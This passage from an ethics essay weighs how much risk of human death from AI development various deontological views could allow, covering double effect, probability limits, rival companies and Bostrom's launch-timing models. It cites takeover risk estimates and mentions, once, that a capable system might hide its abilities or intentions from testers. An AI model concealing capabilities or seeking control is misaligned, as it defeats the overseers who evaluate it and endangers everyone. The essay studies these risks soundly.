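The researcher who is okay with extinction could defend himself much as the terror bomber does. He could say that he isn't trying to kill anybody, that his project would succeed just as well if everyone survived, and that nobody's death is part of his reason for building the system. On all three of Huemer's accounts, he wouldn't be killing anyone intentionally.

But the bomber's plan depends on hitting the people in the city, since bombing an empty city would frighten the enemy much less. He is indifferent only to whether those people are innocent. The researcher's plan doesn't depend on harming anyone, so the plea that fails for the bomber seems to succeed for the researcher, at least as a reply to the charge of intentional killing.

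People may find this hard to accept because they dislike his attitude. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a trolley heading for a rare wildflower. If a man diverts the trolley to save the flower and kills a worker on another track, people may be inclined to say that he intended the worker's death. When somebody diverts a trolley to save five people, they tend to call the one death a side effect, even though it plays the same role in both plans. People who call the researcher a would-be murderer may likewise be expressing their disgust rather than describing his intentions.

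He would have a weaker defence if the plan required taking away what people need to live. Suppose he wanted AIs to have all the world's farmland and electricity, and said he intended only the transfer, not the starvation that followed. This is like shoving a soldier onto a live grenade and saying you intended only to use his body as a shield. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks we would certainly say that whoever shoved him intended the harm. Some harms seem too close to the agent's means to count as side effects, but there is no agreed way to tell which ones. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

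Warren Quinn suggested asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and whether that involvement contributes to the harm. Someone who shoves the soldier clearly uses him in this way. So does a company that releases an unsafe AI system to learn from the accidents it causes. If a company tries to keep a system under control and fails, it hasn't used the victims in this way.

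But an absolutist couldn't simply forbid everything that fails Quinn's test. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient deliberately exposes her to a risk of death, and if she dies from it, his intended act contributed to her death. A parent who throws a child from a burning building does much the same. The encyclopedia says double effect can't explain why these acts are permissible, because the risk is part of the rescuer's means and not a side effect. Quinn didn't treat the distinction as absolute, and thought only that harming people in this way needed a larger benefit to justify it.

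Indifference may still be wrong for another reason. Lazar says that Allie disrespects her victim by running a high risk for profit. By this he means that she doesn't care enough about the victim's life, which requires no ill will. It makes no difference if she regrets the death or believes that she is sending the victim to eternal life in heaven. The researcher's belief that the human spirit will live on in machines is no better an excuse.

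However, this argument also applies to builders who dread extinction. If two companies run the same risk of killing everyone for the same benefit, both show the same disrespect by Lazar's test, even if one chief executive is untroubled by the risk and the other dreads it. Regret makes a difference if it changes what people do. Someone who fears mass death has a reason to look for signs of danger and to stop if he finds them, while someone who is okay with it has much less reason to look.

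### Losing income, land or power

An AI transition could also displace people without killing them. They would then have different complaints, depending on what they lost and how they lost it.

Some companies openly aim to replace human workers. Qureshi, in a podcast summary, cites start-ups such as Mechanize, with slogans about automating and replacing "all human labour". Competition doesn't normally violate anyone's rights. Candle makers, for example, had no right to keep their customers after electric light was invented. If nearly everyone lost their income at once, many people would say that those affected had a right to enough food and shelter. But that would be a right to help, which most absolutists distinguish from the right not to be killed. Letting people starve would violate the right to help, and using force to keep them away from food would also violate the right not to be killed.

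Taking people's land by force violates their property rights, and threatening to shoot those who refuse to leave also threatens their lives. Buying the land at the market price seems to violate neither their property rights nor their right to life. But if AI companies became rich enough to outbid everyone else for land and food, the rest of the population could end up in much the same position as if someone had forced them off their land. An absolute right against force gives people little protection from being outbid.

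The loss of political power is harder to assess, because some people argue that humans ought to give it up. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than any human. According to the essay, there should first be strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should also be good at moral philosophy, open to changing their minds and consistent in what they want, and they should have succeeded at less important decisions, such as running a company.

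The man whom Teslo met thinks humans will lose power whether he likes it or not, whereas Bentham's Bulldog recommends that loss as a means to better decisions. Bentham's Bulldog rejects the compromise of letting humans overrule AI advisers, comparing it to letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. If losing political power is a serious harm, the doctrine of double effect counts more heavily against this proposal than against the man's resignation, because the proposal uses the loss as a means. That seems odd, since Bentham's Bulldog attaches many more safeguards to the change. But Bentham's Bulldog doubts that losing political power is a serious harm, and suggests that democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions.

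The method of transfer also matters, because seizing the government and abolishing elections would violate people's political rights much more clearly than either of two arrangements that Bentham's Bulldog suggests. The first is to give political rights to digital minds, meaning conscious beings that exist as software, which could become so numerous that they made nearly every decision. No human would have to lose the vote, just as nobody loses it when a new generation comes of age. That comparison would fail if a company could manufacture a majority, and the essay recommends tight controls on who may create such AIs. The second arrangement is for humans to keep the solar system and leave decisions about the rest of the universe to AIs.

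Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans, handing over power might greatly benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a say, and that this would surely be worth it. A moderate deontologist could agree if he trusted the figures. Someone who thought political rights were absolute could not, but an absolutist about killing doesn't have to hold that view. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety support handing over control, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the general public.

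Even a peaceful transfer of power could put lives at risk later. People who could no longer overrule or switch off the AIs would stay alive only as long as the AIs let them. That might be safe if the AIs were reliably benevolent, which is why Bentham's Bulldog wants to be sure of their goals first, except when the alternative is worse. An absolutist can't allow that exception if handing over control is too likely to get people killed.

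### Why good intentions aren't enough

Someone who causes a death as a side effect still needs a serious enough reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. He intends only to relieve the pain and foresees that the patient will die, but clearly he mustn't do it. The case of the rescuer in the jeep, who doesn't intend the pedestrian's death either, shows that even saving five lives may not be a serious enough reason.

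People must also look for less harmful ways to achieve the same good. The political theorist Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must accept extra danger, or give up some advantage, to reduce the harm they do to civilians. The laws of war similarly require armies to take all feasible precautions to avoid killing civilians, to warn them of attacks when circumstances allow, and, as far as possible, to move them away from military targets.

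AI developers can't move people away from a danger that covers the whole planet, so they would have to rely more on other precautions. They can test a system before releasing it, tell the public what could go wrong, and delay the release if that would make the system safer. If a company could halve the chance of a catastrophe by waiting a year but went ahead to beat a competitor, it would fail this requirement even if nobody there wanted anyone to die. The company couldn't excuse itself just by pointing out that the AI would do the killing, any more than the arms trader could by blaming the dictator.

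Criminal law treats recklessness (roughly, knowingly taking an unjustified risk) as a fault of its own. Most people do the same outside the law. The man whose trip to buy running shoes would release a deadly virus doesn't want to kill anybody, but nobody would think this made the trip all right. T. M. Scanlon and some other philosophers go further and deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible in the way the doctrine claims. They think a bad intention shows a fault in the agent's reasoning, but the act may be permissible or wrong for other reasons.

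Critics of double effect also complain that its fourth condition is too vague to settle difficult cases, because it requires a good enough reason for causing harm without specifying which reasons are good enough. One recent Catholic account lists several factors to consider, including how bad the harm is and how certain it is to happen. That seems sensible, but it means the absolutist still has to think about probabilities.

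This is especially awkward for an absolutist who forbids only intended killing. Suppose a company believes that its next system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of leading to trillions of happy lives. It has taken every precaution it can think of and doesn't intend anybody's death. If the fourth condition just means that the expected good must outweigh the expected harm, the company may go ahead. The absolute ban then protects people from murder but not from the kind of accident AI researchers fear. To protect them from both, the absolutist would also need a limit on the risk of unintended killing that no benefit could override, and would have to say how high to set it.

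## How much risk of death from AI would each view allow?

Suppose a company is considering two AI policies. Policy A has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and otherwise kills nobody. Policy B gives each person an independent one-in-a-million chance of death, perhaps through rare failures in medical and transport systems that everyone uses. On average, A would kill 80 million people and B would kill 8,000. But B is practically certain to kill somebody, because the chance that all eight billion survive is one divided by a number with 3,475 digits.

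Most people would say A is far worse, because its expected death toll is 10,000 times as high and everyone dies if it goes wrong. But several of the views discussed so far rank the policies the other way round or treat them alike. In the table, "allowed" means that a large enough benefit could justify the policy, and "forbidden" means that no benefit could.

| View | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
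| Any risk of killing is forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Only certain killing is forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only intended killing is forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| At most a 2% chance of killing anyone | Allowed | Forbidden |
| At most a 0.1% risk to each person | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Lexicographic, any number of killings counts as one | Forbidden, but better than B | Forbidden |
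| Lexicographic, each victim counts | Forbidden | Forbidden, but better than A |
| Bounded, a mass killing counts as one | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Bounded, each victim counts | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Moderate, one killing outweighs 100 lives saved | Allowed to save 8 billion lives | Allowed to save 800,000 lives |

(The lexicographic rows assume that the company could instead do nothing, and that doing nothing would carry less risk of killing.)

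### Two limits with opposite verdicts

A 2 per cent limit on the chance of killing anyone allows policy A, which has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and forbids policy B, which will almost certainly kill somebody. A 0.1 per cent limit on the risk to each person forbids A, which exposes each person to a 1 per cent risk, and allows B, which exposes each person to a risk of one in a million.

Setting the limits differently wouldn't remove the conflict. B is more likely than A to kill at least one person, so no limit on the chance of killing anyone can allow B and forbid A. A is more dangerous than B for every individual, so no limit on individual risk can allow A and forbid B. An absolutist could require a policy to pass both tests, which would rule out A and B. But the limit on the chance of killing anyone would also rule out mass vaccinations and criminal courts, the cases that led people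 to count risks person by person.

The individual limit gives the more sensible answer on these two policies, but it still allows far too much risk from policies like B. If the company raised each person's independent risk to just under 0.1 per cent, the policy would kill almost eight million people and still fall within the limit.

The individual limit allows policies like A only a small chance of killing somebody, because everyone would die together. Under A, that chance and the risk to each person are both 1 per cent. If a catastrophe instead killed a random tenth of humanity, a 1 per cent chance of it would put each person's risk at 0.1 per cent, which is exactly the limit.

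Smith's normic account does not use these percentages. It treats a harm as riskier the less explanation it would need, so what it implies about A depends on whether a catastrophe would be abnormal. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out in November 2026 that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). If that is the normal pattern, keeping control of a superintelligence would need a special explanation, and losing it would need hardly any. The normic risk of A would then be high even if the probability of catastrophe were much lower than 1 per cent. A developer who regards its safeguards as reliable would say that the normic risk is low, because a disaster would require several of them to fail. On this account, the disagreement is therefore about what counts as normal for a technology with no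 track record, rather than how likely a disaster is.

### Does a mass killing count once or eight billion times?

The lexicographic view compares killings first and considers benefits only to break ties. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an act scores −1 if it violates the constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so A has an expected score of −0.01 and B a score of almost exactly −1. A company that had to choose between them would have to choose A, risking everyone's life to avoid 8,000 deaths. If each victim counts separately, A scores −80,000,000 and B scores −8,000, so the company would have to choose B. This result is much better, but the company still couldn't choose B over doing nothing, however many lives B would save.

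Lee-Stronach's suggestion to ignore very small risks would relax the second version, but in the wrong way. Nobody would ignore a 1 per cent chance of extinction. But if the company considered B's danger to each person separately, it could ignore each one-in-a-million chance of death and so overlook 8,000 deaths, much as Doris overlooked the danger from her missile.

The same choice about counting arises on the bounded view. The earlier figures were at most 100 for doing good and a loss of 1,000 for a killing, so the ceiling on the risk of one killing is 10 per cent. If a mass killing counts as a single violation, the same ceiling applies to the risk of killing everyone. Policy A then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Saving two lives is worth about 16.7 on the earlier formula, so the company could run a 1 per cent risk of human extinction to save two people, which is an unacceptable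 result.

If each death adds its full weight, killing everyone is a loss of eight trillion. The highest allowed probability of killing everyone is then 100 divided by eight trillion, or 1.25 in 100 billion. Policy A exceeds this limit by a factor of 800 million. Only the expected number of killings matters in this version, so the same limit applies to each person's risk under a policy like B. Policy B exceeds it by a factor of 80,000.

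An absolutist might look for something in between, such as a loss that grows with the square root of the number of victims, so that killing four people is twice as bad as killing one. Killing everyone is then a loss of about 89 million, and the ceiling is about 1.1 in a million. That sounds more reasonable, but the same formula makes A less bad than a policy that is certain to kill one million people, although A's expected death toll is 80 times as high. According to the encyclopedia, this is a general drawback of bounded theories, which favour gambling when the possible losses are close to the lower bound.

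### The Faust parameter

In 2023 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, proposed the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?* A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson confessed that his might be as high as 2 per cent.

This is how much risk Aaronson would accept for one particular reward. He might accept less for a better search engine, or more for a cure for every disease. An absolutist needs a different kind of probability threshold, one that stays the same whatever the reward.

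Some readers also took the 2 per cent as Aaronson's estimate of the danger. In a later post, Aaronson (*Why am I not terrified of AI?*) pointed out that he had never said so. He then gave an estimate, also about 2 per cent, of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

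The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction that someone would accept from continued AI development. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to open for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström concedes that a new AI system could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts eight billion lives at stake, rather than the four in the car.

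He wouldn't worry about a system with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilization, because crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He is less sure about a one in a million chance. Such a system would kill 8,000 people on average, as many as Policy B, which he thinks deserves very serious weight. But he won't call the risk forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

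That hesitation is reasonable, but it doesn't help an absolutist choose a rule. Policy B and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone carry the same risk for each person and the same expected death toll. A limit on individual risk therefore allows both or forbids both, but a 2 per cent limit on the chance of killing anyone forbids Policy B and allows the one-in-a-million chance, even though only the latter could end humanity.

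Häggström also calculates that if we count the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in future, a one-in-a-million risk means losing ten billion lives on average. He now considers this calculation an impractical detour when AI threatens people already alive. An absolutist about killing can also leave future people out, because someone who is never born hasn't been killed.

Häggström does not give an exact value for his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far above one in 10³⁰ and far below the risk in 2025, which he judged to be in double-digit percentages.

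### What happens after 35 releases

His main objection to a figure like 2 per cent is that companies might apply it to each new system. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he says, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

The agglomeration problem arises again here, with everyone's life at stake in each release. If each release carries an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 50.3 per cent after 34 releases and 49.3 per cent after 35. With Policy A's 1 per cent risk, the chance falls below half after 69 releases.

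The releases may not be independent. Suppose every company trains its systems in much the same way, and there is a 2 per cent chance that this method produces systems that will kill everyone. Then the first release carries the whole risk, and if people survive it, the next 34 are safe. The real situation is probably somewhere between this case and full independence. A harmless release is some evidence that the next one will be harmless, but only weak evidence if the next system can do things that the last one couldn't. Häggström suspects that tests of dangerous abilities have seemed to work mainly because no system has yet been capable enough to challenge them seriously.

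An absolutist could apply the 2 per cent limit to all releases together. Spread evenly over 35 independent releases, it allows each a risk of about 0.058 per cent, or one in 1,700. But nobody knows how many releases there will be. A limit that halves with each release would avoid this problem, because 1 per cent, 0.5, 0.25 and so on never add up to more than 2 per cent. The risk from the tenth release would have to be below one in 51,000. It would be demanding, but not absurd, to require developers to make each system twice as safe as the last while also making it more powerful.

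### How should rival companies share a limit?

Häggström lists releases from several companies, and it isn't obvious whether one company has to count another's. If companies are like Nozick's bystander, who is responsible only for his own killings, each has a separate 2 per cent limit. If four companies each use all of theirs, the total risk is 7.8 per cent, and if ten do, it is 18.3 per cent, even though no company has exceeded its limit.

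The people at risk would find it hard to accept a separate limit for each company. If a woman has a right not to face more than a 2 per cent chance of being killed by AI, it makes no difference to her whether the danger comes from one company or ten. An absolutist who bases the limit on what each victim can claim should therefore apply it to the total risk from all companies, and will have to say how much of that risk each company may impose.

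Dividing the 2 per cent limit equally among four companies would give each about 0.5 per cent. But when a fifth company arrived, the others might already have used their shares, and any company could double its share by splitting in two. Allocating the limit first come, first served would be worse. The first company to finish a dangerous system could use the whole 2 per cent, and a careful rival would then have to cancel a project with a risk of one in a million. This rule would also encourage companies to rush, which makes these systems dangerous.

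A government could license the projects expected to do the most good for the least risk. It could also sell shares of the risk limit, as some governments sell permits to pollute, though an absolutist may dislike a market in chances of killing people. Either approach would need an authority over every developer. No such authority exists for companies in rival countries, so each government would have to guess how much of the limit other countries would use.

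A company might reply that somebody else will build the system anyway. Häggström lists this among the likely reasons why companies take such risks, but says that explaining their behaviour doesn't excuse it. The reply has some force if the company really replaces a rival, since Unruh's example of swapping one loose rock for another suggests that a company does much less wrong if it leaves everyone's risk unchanged. But if a rival is going to run a 2 per cent risk regardless, a company that adds an independent 2 per cent raises the total to 3.96 per cent, so nearly all of its own risk is new. The history Häggström recounts fits this second case better. The founders of OpenAI distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI, so each attempt to put the technology in better hands added another developer to the race.

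### When experts disagree about the probability

Nobody knows the figure for any actual AI policy, and estimates differ enormously. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, adds that he called a takeover something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

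These are estimates of the probability of a takeover, which Christiano defines as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling Earth as humans do now. Applying an absolute right not to be killed requires the probability that people are killed. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die in a takeover, but gives no number. If we suppose a 10 per cent chance of takeover, an even chance that a takeover kills people, and that a tenth of humanity dies if it does, each person's risk of death is 0.5 per cent. That is below a 2 per cent limit but five times a limit of 0.1 per cent.

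Surveys are no easier to use. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about the next five years. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent. But a "catastrophe" could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, so an absolutist can't use the figure to work out how likely anyone is to be killed. The study also cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent.

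Developers' own assessments sound less alarming. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report concluding that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The evaluation organization METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They thought the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is consistent with Christiano's view, because METR was assessing models that existed in July and he was mostly worried about what companies would build next.

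Defenders of a threshold view can at least say that the relevant probability is the one the evidence supports. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. As Häggström recalls, they found this very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead without it. We now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but that doesn't settle whether the people in charge were entitled to go ahead, just as Jill's luck with a drug wouldn't settle whether she should have prescribed it. A company's optimism can't make a risk acceptable either. If a company's own beliefs set the probability, the least worried company would be allowed to take the greatest risks.

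When the evidence is disputed, the usual approach is to average the estimates, giving more weight to those that seem more reliable. High estimates can then raise the average a great deal. Suppose a government thinks that Christiano's kind of argument supports a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that the opposing arguments support practically no risk. To stay below a limit of 2 per cent, it must give Christiano's kind of argument less than a fifth of the weight. To stay below 0.1 per cent, it must give it less than a hundredth, which is hard to justify when Christiano helped to create the technology.

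Some people would rather use the highest credible estimate, since being wrong could be fatal. But someone then has to decide who is credible, or anyone who announced a 99 per cent risk could stop any project. Others might let a company go ahead if it is 95 per cent sure that the risk is below the limit. But a project could pass that test and still exceed a 2 per cent limit overall. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the real risk is 50 per cent, that possibility alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

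Häggström argues that developers should have to prove that a system's risk is small before releasing it. This burden of proof fits an absolute right well, since a court likewise requires the prosecution to prove guilt and doesn't seek a compromise between the two sides. But such proof may not be possible yet. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in a thousand trials, engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Developers can't run such trials on humanity's future, so they have to rely on indirect tests. Häggström objects that no set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet, and that a capable system might hide its abilities or intentions from the testers. If he is right, requiring proof that the risk is below 0.1 per cent amounts to a ban until someone finds a better kind of evidence.

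Outsiders also can't examine everything a company knows. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

People don't always need to agree on the exact risk. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) describes a disagreement between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about whether AI will surpass every human expert in a rapid burst of progress before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50, but both think either figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Someone who believes in a limit of 0.1 per cent likewise doesn't need to decide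 between a 3 per cent chance of extinction this century and a 10 per cent chance next year, because both are far above the limit. The exact estimate matters much more for a limit of 2 per cent, because some estimates for a single system might exceed it and others might not.

### Limits in words

A strict absolutist would want rules that give a number for the acceptable risk of death, but the company frameworks Häggström describes don't give one. The first version of OpenAI's framework rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and the ability to act independently, and the company used the highest rating to decide whether it could release the model. These ratings measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to kill anyone. Human-rights law's test of a "real and immediate" risk doesn't include a number either. Saeri and colleagues single out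 risks above 10 per cent, but only as a convenient point of comparison.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also grades the risk itself in words. It argues that severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to run through a model's behaviour unnoticed, and that if it does, people or safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, and such a model would cause a catastrophe whenever nothing prevented it. "Very unlikely" could naturally mean 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The risk of catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent, on the first reading and 0.04 per cent on the second. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a 0.1 per cent limit on the risk of death forbids the model on the first reading and allows it on the second.

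## Can benefits, compensation or consent justify the risk?

Even without AI, everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine improves enormously, and very capable AI might improve it. For this reason, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die within months. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Such a patient may be wise to accept a large risk of dying during surgery, and Bostrom argues that humanity may be in the same position.

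For an absolutist, large benefits are not enough to justify a risk. But surgery also differs from Russian roulette because the patient stands to gain from it and has normally agreed to it. And people injured by risky activities can often claim compensation. Any of these facts might make a risk permissible without overriding anybody's rights.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07 per cent of healthy young adults in rich countries die each year, and at that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

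If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after the decision is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

A person who accepted a risk just under the first limit would be trading 40 years of life for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400. Bostrom recognizes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Some of his later models therefore value each extra year less than the one before. Others allow for AI becoming safer while people wait, which changes the question from whether to launch to when to launch.

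Suppose that launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and that each year of research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk. On the simplest of these models, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. Another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But each person would have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying from something else during that year. Since the launch would have a 68 per cent chance of success, this would reduce their chance of living to see a successful launch by about 1.7 points. The gain and the loss roughly balance, so there is no reason to wait longer. If the initial risk were 20 per cent, it would be best to launch immediately.

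The 2.5 per cent figure is too high for the near future. It comes from assuming that people with 40 years left are equally likely to die in each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of about 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but for now a year's delay would cause less than a third as many deaths as the model implies.

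Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations, nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and an attempt to pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret or military programmes. His tentative advice is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then be ready to pause before deploying it, perhaps for months or a few years, because researchers will learn most once they can study the actual system. In reply to critics, he has said that 97 per cent is the level of risk below which a launch raises life expectancy on his assumptions, and isn't meant to be an acceptable level. He also doesn't endorse considering only existing people, though he thinks that view may be part of a more plausible one.

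In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that such disclaimers let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless recommendation. This is a little harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully share. But Bostrom presents the comparison with surgery, which readers are most likely to remember, as correct, without saying that it holds only if future people don't matter.

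Critics have also focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of extinction could, more generally, be the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. In the simple model, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would be exactly as good as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would agree to the first launch, yet the second seems worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replies that the first would have very unequal results, and that actively killing people may be different from allowing technological progress to continue.

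### Is delay a way of killing people?

Bostrom's reply relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, which mostly counts against a launch. Somebody who delays superintelligence allows people to die of cancer and old age. A company that launches a system which then kills everyone has created the danger, not merely allowed progress to continue.

Suppose launching an AI system today has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing everyone and would otherwise end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing, and that a year of further work would remove the danger. Launching now would kill 40 million people on average, while waiting would let about 62 million die. Someone who only counts deaths would launch now. An absolutist who accepts at most a 0.1 per cent risk of killing someone would have to wait, for the same reason that the surgeon in Transplant has to let five patients die rather than kill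 one person for their organs.

This is hard to tell the families of 62 million people, but absolutists accept it in every other case. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks they can't accept it without hypocrisy, since they drive to work and might run someone over. He adds that anyone who argues about which probabilities are acceptable has already conceded to consequentialism. His first point is a good objection to zero tolerance for risk, but in the second he overlooks probability thresholds, which limit risk whatever the benefits.

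A government that bans superintelligence is in a more difficult position than a company that decides not to build it. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns has prevented a rescue, and many deontologists would count that as doing harm rather than only letting the swimmer die. If a company were about to release a cure for ageing and a government stopped it by force, the government might seem responsible for the deaths that followed.

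But suppose the lifeguard's boat has a 1 per cent chance of blowing up and killing everyone on the beach. Anyone who holds him back is then defending those people. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick similarly argues that people who are forbidden to do something risky may sometimes deserve compensation, but that people owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them. A factory's neighbours likewise owe its owner nothing for preventing him from using an efficient but very dangerous process.

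This defence of a ban works only while the risk is higher than people have to accept. If developers reduced the risk to one in a billion and a government still banned the cure, the government would be like the man who holds back an ordinary lifeguard. An absolutist who thinks preventing a rescue can amount to killing should therefore worry about keeping a ban too long, as well as about launching too early.

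### Who would be better off?

The best reply to the absolutist is that a launch might improve the prospects of everyone it endangers, whereas the surgeon in Transplant kills one person for the sake of others. If it did, ex ante contractualists would say that nobody could reasonably reject it. An absolutist could similarly say that the right protects people from being sacrificed for others, and that a gamble that is good for everyone it endangers doesn't sacrifice anyone.

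This condition is easy to meet if the choice is between launching now and never launching, and success would bring 1,400 years of life. Even a child who could expect another 80 years would gain in life expectancy at any risk below 94 per cent. With a smaller benefit, a launch can raise the life expectancy of the old while lowering that of the young. The next table gives an example in which success would add 20 years to everybody's life and the launch has a 30 per cent chance of killing everyone.

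| Person | Years left without a launch | Years left if it succeeds | Expected years if it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 60 | 80 | 56 |
| Average | 40 | 60 | 42 |
| Aged 80 | 8 | 28 | 19.6 |

The launch raises average life expectancy by two years and more than doubles the 80-year-old's, but it cuts the 20-year-old's by four years. For her, it resembles being put at risk for somebody else's benefit.

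The gap also appears when the benefit is huge, if we compare launching now with launching later. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent today and will be 2 per cent in 20 years. A woman of 20 has, say, a 98 per cent chance of living that long. If the launch waits, she has a 96 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch (0.98 × 0.98), compared with 80 per cent if it happens today. A man of 80 has perhaps a 3 per cent chance of living another 20 years, so waiting cuts his chance of survival from 80 per cent to about 3. Launching now is far better for him but clearly worse for her, so we can't justify it by claiming that it is best for everyone.

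Bostrom agrees that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, as do people who have less to lose because their lives are going badly. He points out that many theories of social policy give extra weight to those who are worse off, which is a reason to launch sooner. An exception is what he calls the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 is not much better than reaching it. The young would then have the most to lose, and the best date would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue long lives mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would change.

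Ex ante contractualists might well side with the old man, since he has 77 percentage points of survival chance at stake and the young woman has only 16. But he complains that people won't rescue him from old age, while she complains that they might kill her. Deontologists give more weight to her complaint, and an absolutist whose limit is below 20 per cent has to side with her. An absolutist also can't treat the risk as more acceptable because the person facing it is poor or unhappy. Someone with less to lose may be more willing to gamble, but she has the same right not to be killed as anyone else.

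The argument also depends on whether people could treat ageing without superintelligence. If ordinary research or much less dangerous medical AI produced a treatment, the old could have most of what they wanted without endangering the young. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because each person would be less likely to die in those 50 years than in ten years at present.

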